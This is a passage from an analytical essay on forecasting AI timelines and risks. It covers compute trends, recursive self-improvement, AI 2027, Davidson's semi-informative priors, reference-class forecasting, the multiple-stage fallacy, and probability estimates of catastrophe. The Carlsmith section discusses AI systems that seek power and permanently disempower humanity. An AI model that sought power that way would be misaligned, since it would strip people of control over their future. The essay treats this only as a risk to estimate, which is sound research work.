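| True factors 30% lower | 3.9 | 7.3 × 10⁵ | 17 |
| As estimated | 11.25 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 9.5 |
| True factors 30% higher | 24.7 | 8.5 × 10¹³ | 7 |

The ten-year totals differ by a factor of more than 100 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, but these errors may not be independent, because a fall in AI investment would probably also slow progress in hardware and algorithms.

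An error of 30% is not extreme. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate that puts algorithmic progress at 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and over ten years this difference alone changes the total by a factor of about a thousand. They warn that under such growth even the median forecast may not be very informative for decisions.

In the table, a difference of eight orders of magnitude in total computing changes the arrival date by only ten years. That may be precise enough for people who want a rough date, but ten years is a long time for a government deciding when to regulate.

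A forecaster also has to estimate what abilities a given amount of computing will produce. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and according to Epoch AI its top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, while effective compute has grown exponentially. Usefulness may still be accelerating, since nobody knows how many points separate today's models from an AI that could run a company.

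### When AI does the research

So far, these calculations treat algorithmic progress as a trend that people produce. If AI does more of the research, its output feeds back into its own growth. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = k·A^(1+p)

where A is the capability of the AI, k sets the initial speed, and p determines whether the process speeds up or fades. If p is zero, growth is exponential. If p is positive, growth is hyperbolic and A would reach infinity after a time of 1/(p·k·A₀^p), where A₀ is its starting value. If p is negative, the growth rate falls.

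The value of p depends on how much more research a better AI does and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and every doubling also doubles the research done per month.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Successive doubling times in months |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 … |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 … |
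| 2.5 times | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 … |

In the first row, the doubling times never total more than 48 months, so the curve would reach infinity after four years. In the last row, progress continues but keeps slowing. Research speeds up only if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

With each doubling, twice as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, so useful research might grow only 1.4-fold. The work grows 1.5-fold, so progress would slow down even in the first row. Training also sets a minimum doubling time, because someone has to build a new algorithm into a model before the model can use it for research. Chips, electricity and money run short at some point, so Genewein and colleagues expect real growth to bend into an S-shape, though they do not know where the bend would come.

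We can't estimate p from history, because no earlier technology took over the research that improved it. Computers have helped engineers design better chips for decades, but people made the main decisions, and companies had to keep hiring more of them. The record of AI research is also too short, because AI contributed almost nothing to the research for most of that time. The three rows of the table also look alike at the start. The second doubling takes 9, 12 or 15 months, and the release of one unusually good model could hide that difference.

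### What the companies have measured

AI developers have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

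Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the doubling since March does not necessarily mean that the agents became twice as good.

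The ideas behind new models still come mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers credited humans with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. Some who worked on the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

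None of these numbers measures p. A company could hand over half of its tasks to AI and speed up only slightly if the other half determines when a project finishes. A capability index is closer to what a forecaster needs. ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14. That is 17% faster, but the two figures cover different periods, and larger training runs could explain the difference just as well as research done by AI.

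Google DeepMind looked for an acceleration and found no significant one, according to the first finding on AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. The share of changes that staff handed over completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. An internal index of 92 tests rose 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, a 30% increase that was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

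On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident and attributed part of the lab's recent progress to recursive self-improvement. The interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out, so forecasters can't use the remark in an equation. It need not contradict the October report, since Google released more models in between, but the report has data behind it.

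Better measurements will be hard to get. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or a baseline of only 8 or 40 hours. The benchmark problems also often resemble textbook exercises more than work on leading models. Comparing researchers with and without AI would be ideal, but an accurate experiment is very difficult to run. Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from several kinds of evidence, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. That is still a reasonable reading, although the OpenAI figures have risen quickly since then.

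### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, centred its forecast on the feedback loop. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027, which speeds up its research, and it has a superintelligence by the end of that year. Two versions of a model behind the scenario gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong.

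One version extrapolated METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. In some runs of the model the horizon grew exponentially, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the faster curve in June 2025. If its first doubling takes six months, all the doublings together take five years, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its present value.

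Suppose that an AI needs ten more doublings to become a superhuman coder. On the accelerating curve, where each doubling takes less time than the last, this takes 39 months. If present systems were a thousand times less capable, they would need twenty doublings, but the date would be only 14 months later. With exponential growth, it would be five years later. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and surprisingly little on measurements of real AI systems. There is some reason to expect an accelerating curve, since someone who can do a one-year project can probably do a two-year one as well, but there were too few data to show that the curve had this shape.

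The forecasters corrected parts of the model, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from 2031 to 2033. At the end of 2025 the team replaced the old equations with the AI Futures Model, which simulates effective compute, coding and research together. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

A revision in mid-2026 reduced the model's dependence on time horizons. It now also uses AI companies' revenue and the team's preferred measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner fire its programmers than stop using AI for code. The team's simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles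 every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the first half of 2028.

But estimates of the present uplift differ, and the forecast date depends on which one is used. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time, the automated coder is 44 months away. Starting from 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that the surveys suggest, it is nine months away, nearly three years sooner.

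Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him basically the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views. All three methods also extend recent growth, so a slowdown would make all three wrong. A third member of the team got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model, but considered that too confident and lowered it to 60%.

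The same revision accounted for the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The team also clarified that its dates are conditional forecasts, meaning that the probabilities assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down, the automated coder could arrive years later than forecast even if the model is right about the technology.

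### Continuing the present design

All of these models assume that the future system will be a continuation of present ones. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model with 2020 architectures, made steadily more efficient. The AI Futures Model adds AI researchers, but they still improve the same kind of system. Effective compute also depends on this assumption. An algorithm triples effective compute if an older algorithm would need three times as many chips to do the same job. If a new method did something that the old one couldn't do with any amount of computing, the multiplier would have no meaning.

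The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's model on these grounds. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money could buy an airplane in 1900. That has not happened so far, and progress has mostly followed the scaling trends. The closest thing to a new paradigm has been reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. They are still large neural networks, but Epoch's index has risen 14 points a year since they appeared, against 6 for models without reasoning. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have underestimated the rate of progress by more than half. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

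*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, by Holden Karnofsky, defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive. If training one enormous model would work by 2050, then transformative AI should arrive by about 2050 at the latest, since researchers may find a cheaper method first. Yudkowsky used similar reasoning to argue for earlier dates. Karnofsky's argument is good as long as the enormous model would work and somebody pays for it. If present methods stop improving before they reach the target, or investors lose patience, transformative AI could arrive later.

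For other designs, a model of this kind may not give a useful date. Byrnes's estimate for his undiscovered brain-like algorithm implies about 2 × 10²² operations of training, a fifth of what GPT-3 took. Developers had enough computing power for that before 2020, so the model would give a date that has already passed. If Byrnes is right, developers still lack the algorithm, and trends in computing power don't show when somebody will discover it.

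## Probabilities for events that have never happened

A forecaster with no trend to extend can still count failures. The simplest estimate of the probability of success, successes divided by attempts, is zero for anything nobody has built. That method would have given powered flight no chance in 1902. Seventy failures are stronger evidence than seven that something is hard to build, but no number of failures proves that the next attempt will fail.

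### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better formula in the 18th century. He assumed that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before any attempts, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

Imagine picking p at random between 0 and 1, and then another random number for each attempt. An attempt succeeds if its number is below p. If the first n attempts all fail, p must be the smallest of n + 1 random numbers, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). If the next m attempts fail too, p must be the smallest of n + m + 1 numbers, which has a probability of 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of m more failures after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

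m/(n + m + 1)

One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Researchers have worked on AI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year counts as one attempt, they had failed 70 times by 2026, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. But AI research before the deep-learning boom was so different that someone could reasonably start counting in 2012. That leaves 14 failures and raises the chance to 10/25, or 40%.

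Counting months instead of years barely changes the first answer, since 840 failed months give 12.5%. The answer changes a lot when attempts are measured by something other than time, such as research work. For the 16 years after 2020, Davidson got 20% by counting each year as an attempt, but 71% by counting each researcher's year of work as one. The rule's result also doesn't depend on how hard the goal is, so superintelligence gets the same 12% as AGI.

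The worst fault of Laplace's rule is its starting assumption. In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Changing the assumption can also make the forecast extremely low. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise trusted Laplace. After 70 years without AGI, that person would be 95% sure it was impossible, and would give it a 0.7% chance of arriving in the next ten years, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule alone.

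### Davidson's lower starting point

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, meaning the chance that the very first attempt succeeds. If that is 1/N, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. These are the results for the ten years after 2026:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
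|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting year hardly matters in the lower rows, because anyone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years of failure. An initial yearly chance of 1/1000 falls only to 1/1070 after those failures. Davidson concludes that a long record of failure is a good reason to doubt that AGI is very near, but it can't justify an extremely low probability. Anyone with such a low estimate must have started out thinking AGI was very hard.

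The estimate now depends mostly on the first-trial probability. Davidson set it mainly by looking at technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he settled on a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

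Davidson compared this with other kinds of event. By his count, perhaps two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a yearly chance below 1/130. The research group AI Impacts had found that a well-known open mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson considered the data on conjectures the best available for any of these comparisons, but also the least relevant.

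Davidson also checked what the method would imply for other technologies. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality, which could fall into the same classes as AGI. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each gets a high first-trial probability, the model predicts frequent revolutions. Davidson expected fewer than one every two decades, so he took 1/100 as a rough upper limit for the first-trial probability.

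### Counting researchers and computation

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of an attempt. One counts each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years, as an attempt. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because each further discovery tends to take more work. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, while AI research seemed to be growing by about 11%, which gives AI about two and a half times as many attempts per year.

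The other definition is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson compared computation with research using the AlexNet measurement that Cotra also relied on. Better algorithms had halved the computation needed about 5.5 times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

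| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He chose the starting weights by intuition, putting 10% on AGI being impossible and splitting the rest equally among the three definitions. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

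These numbers are meant for someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard each year only how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not arrived, so they leave out how good AI has become. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It did not arrive, so the lower figure now applies. Over those same years, AI went from GPT-3 to agents that write most of the code at some leading companies. Anyone who uses the 4.6% today has to account for that progress separately, and it may well outweigh the starting estimate.

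### What the reviewers objected to

Davidson published three academic reviews with the report. One reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question so far, but would not have bet money on the result. The reviewer mainly objected that a single probability does not show how little anyone knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, though a careful person might treat them differently. The reviewer preferred a set of weighted probabilities and a decision rule that accounts for the disagreement among them.

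Davidson's reply gave an example in which the choice of rule changes the decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and that not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally plausible models put AGI far away. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average doesn't invest. But investing can turn out at most 1 worse than the alternative, while not investing can turn out 2 worse, so someone who wants to limit the worst regret invests.

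Other reviewers thought the estimate too precise for such vague inputs, and suggested a wider range or no exact probability. This view dates back to at least 1854, when the logician George Boole, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, called it "unphilosophical" to assume that every expectation has a numerical strength. A participant in the discussion of *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* proposes that the range should be wider when there are fewer precedents. That seems sensible, though nobody has a formula for how wide it should be.

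Another reviewer thought the model was too simple for the dates it was applied to. If AGI needs several breakthroughs in sequence, its yearly chance of arriving starts near zero, rises, and only later declines. Davidson's curve falls from the first year, so it could be badly wrong about early dates, and 2036 was early by his own estimates. He had tested models with several steps, adjusted to give AGI the same chance of arriving within a century as the simple model did. After about 50 years of effort, their results were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This was partly because they contain no information about how many steps remain, which people who study AI most want to know.

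A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the approach useless, because AI research never had a clear-cut first trial. Davidson can avoid that problem by starting from the 25% chance within a century instead of a first trial, which gives the same results. He still has to justify the 25%, which he does with the list of past technologies.

### Reference classes, where they work and where they don't

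Forecasters use such lists in reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar projects. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned its value in the 1970s, while on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in about two years, but one of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo later called this kind of reasoning the outside view. The inside view works from the details of the plan, and planners who use it tend to overlook delays they can't yet imagine.

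Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a method for builders. He and his colleagues collected the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects and found that railways cost an average of 45% more than planned. In 2004 Britain's transport department began telling rail planners to add 40% to their estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. This works because there are many finished railways, they resemble each other in the ways that affect cost, and somebody recorded their estimated and final costs.

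Nobody has built AGI, so the forecaster has to decide which other things resemble it. Davidson's reviewers suggested several more classes, including one of six ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, predicting the future, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last. If each ambition is about 3,000 years old, that is one success in a combined total of roughly 18,000 years. The table applies three classes to AGI, assuming a constant yearly chance of success in each.

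| AGI as an example of | Record | Yearly chance | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research field's central goal | 11 successes, median 75 years | 1 in 110 | 9% |
| A well-known open problem | AI Impacts' count of conjectures | 1 in 170 | 6% |
| An ancient ambition | 1 of 6 achieved | 1 in 18,000 | 0.06% |

Each class is defensible. AI is a research field with AGI as a central goal, AGI is a famous unsolved problem, and the ancient Greeks told stories about artificial servants. Yet the highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest. Someone could reasonably reject the third class because the Greeks had no computers, but that is an argument about how AGI would be built, the kind the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

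### A label for too many methods

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people used "outside view" to mean much more than reasoning from reference classes. He had heard them use it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting intuitively for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. "Inside view" had become just as vague, and people had applied both labels to Cotra's model of computing trends. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

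Kokotajlo worried that people trusted the weaker methods because of reference class forecasting's good reputation. A person who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo also quoted the claim that, since nobody has ever seen AGI take off, people must rely on the outside view to understand it. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count. He proposed dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the specific method instead.

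One reader replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to stop using them. The reader found the outside view useful in practice and suggested asking people what they meant by it. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own.

Another reader defended the distinction itself. Arguments on the "outside" list rest mostly on patterns, while those on the "inside" list rely on claims about how something works. The difference is real and may be worth naming. But the evidence for reference classes comes from cases like Flyvbjerg's railways and doesn't extend to every argument that starts from a pattern. The same reader agreed that people had overstated the strength of Hanson's argument from farming and industry to AI by calling it an outside view.

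### The missing record of failures

The best base rate for an unbuilt design would be the share of similar proposals that people eventually built. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many proposals there were. Histories of technology describe the rocket and the telephone in detail, but an idea that nobody built may survive only in an old magazine, if anywhere. For example, if 11 goals comparable to Davidson's 11 successes failed, the success rate is half, but if 200 failed, it is about 5%.

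Better records exist in a few fields. Mathematicians publish conjectures before anyone knows whether they can be solved, so AI Impacts could count the open ones as well as the solved ones. Drug companies generally have to register human trials, and roughly one in ten drugs that enter them is approved. But that rate would be far lower if it included every molecule a chemist once thought promising, and a design that exists only as a sketch is more like those molecules than like a drug in trials.

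In 2021 Davidson called for two sets of data that his method lacked. The first was a list of goals as central to their fields as AGI is to AI, with the share that scientists achieved. The second was a list of predictions of transformative technologies made between about 1850 and 1920, including those that seemed crazy at the time, with the share that came true. Studies of old forecasts can supply part of the second list, but only for ideas that somebody thought worth publishing.

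Whoever makes these lists will also need rules for what counts as a success. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have turned lead into gold by firing lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light. The gold was expensive to make and lasted a fraction of a second. Counting it as a success would double the success rate of the ancient ambitions.

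## Arguments with many steps and the chance that the argument is wrong

A base rate treats the arrival of a new system as a single event, but most arguments about unbuilt designs have several steps: somebody finds a method, a company pays for it, the hardware is fast enough, and the result behaves as expected. If the conclusion needs every step, its probability is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Seven steps at 80% each give 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

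| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 7 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 70% | 46% |
| 80% | 51% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which violates the conjunction rule of probability. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

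Some respondents may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem in an experiment at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The first group typically answered 0.14%, and the second about 0.5%. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "a break without an invasion". The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe, even though requiring both events made it less likely.

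A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. That is only weak evidence against its main claim, because most of the details are illustrations that the claim doesn't need. An estimate of how likely the claim is should multiply only the probabilities of the steps that the claim depends on.

### The opposite error

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also give a result that is much too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him a 2% chance, which is about what six stages at 50% each give. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the forecast as an example of a faulty method, though one surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong.

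Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says the main fault is forgetting that each probability must be conditional on success at all the earlier stages. Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 at every stage, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won several contests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a design needs seven steps and there is an even chance that the whole field is easy or hard. Each step has a 99% chance of success if the field is easy and a 61% chance if it is hard, so any step considered alone has an 80% chance. The chance that all seven succeed is the average of 0.99⁷ and 0.61⁷, or 48%, whereas treating the steps as independent would give 0.8⁷, or 21%. Someone who has seen six steps succeed should conclude that the field is probably easy and give the last step a 97% chance.

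Another fault is a reluctance to give any step a high probability. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks this down into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Many people would have called that 90% overconfident. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can make any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. At 80% per step, ten steps give 11% and twenty give 1%.

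The last fault is leaving out alternative routes. If three independent routes to a system each have a 21% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a long list of routes inflates the total, just as a long list of steps shrinks it. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one works. If all ten need the same missing component, that chance can't be higher than the chance that somebody makes the component.

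Multiplying the probabilities is still valid. The mistakes are in the numbers people use and in their choice of which steps are necessary.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains one of the best-known estimates of this kind. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

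| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
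| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to double the original estimate to 10%, and few people could defend choosing 65% over 75% for events decades away. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

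He knew about the multiple stage fallacy and tried to guard against it by restating the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplying these also gives about 5%, but he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that using six premises had not lowered the estimate. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how much has to go wrong.

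The AI safety researcher Nate Soares used the shorter version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. The two men differ by a factor of 1.3 on whether the systems will be feasible, 2.7 on whether safe ones will be much harder to build, and nearly 5 on whether the unsafe ones will then cause a catastrophe, so they should spend most of their time on the last premise. The method is probably more useful for finding such disagreements than for estimating the overall probability, since neither man's total has a track record behind it.

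Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument makes survival the default, because it lists what must happen for humanity to lose control. Soares thinks humanity has to get several difficult things right to survive, so survival should be the outcome that requires many steps. Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, made a similar complaint and put the risk at 30%. Both framings are legitimate and would give the same answer if people's probabilities were consistent, but often they aren't.

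Other reviewers thought Carlsmith's number was too high. The median estimate in twelve reviews that Open Philanthropy collected was about 3%, with estimates ranging from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77%. Thorstad gave only 0.1% to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build and 0.5% to the loss of all human power. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he distrusted the multiplication.

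Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, tried to handle this disagreement by using a range of values for each step instead of a single number. His best estimate was about 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But a risk that is probably small can still be large on average. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%. In three of the four combinations the product is below 1%, but the average over all four is 25%. Someone who has to decide without knowing which combination is true should use the average.

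### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

All the estimates so far assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to drop that assumption. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A report gives only P(X|A), because no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

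Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks the disaster is unlikely even if the report is flawed, and gives that one in a thousand as well. The result is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

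One in a thousand is a generous assumption. By one estimate, journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives depend on getting them right.

Ord and colleagues separate three places where an argument can fail:

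- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **The model.** In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, designers expected 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They understood the general theory well.
- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.

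If calculation mistakes are independent of the rest, P(A) is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is right. A longer argument is more likely to contain a mistake. One safety study for a particle collider took about 30 steps to show that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, which is over a million times the risk that the study calculated.

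Researchers found a flaw in this reasoning after the collider had run for five years. Part of the evidence was that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't. The corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. An argument can therefore be flawed and its conclusion still be true, so the estimate of P(X) depends heavily on P(X|not A), the number for which there is usually the least evidence.

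Adding a second argument can make a conclusion more reliable if it shares no theory or data with the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Stating a smaller probability of disaster does not reduce the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of the Large Hadron Collider producing a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument for that figure had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

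A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate is about one in ten million.

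### "Impossible" and "certain"

When a critic claims to have shown that a design is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, and the whole probability comes from the chance that the critic is wrong. The same formula lowers the confidence of enthusiasts. These numbers are invented:

| Verdict on a design | Chance the argument is sound | Chance of success if sound | Chance of success if not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
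| Impossible, because it breaks a well-tested physical law | 99.99% | 0% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Impossible, according to a model of its parts | 90% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Almost certain to work, by a long argument | 80% | 99% | 30% | 85% |

The star-powered computer that tries every 256-bit key belongs in the first row. Newcomb's case against aircraft and Smalley's "fat fingers" argument belong in the second row, because each man modelled the wrong machine.

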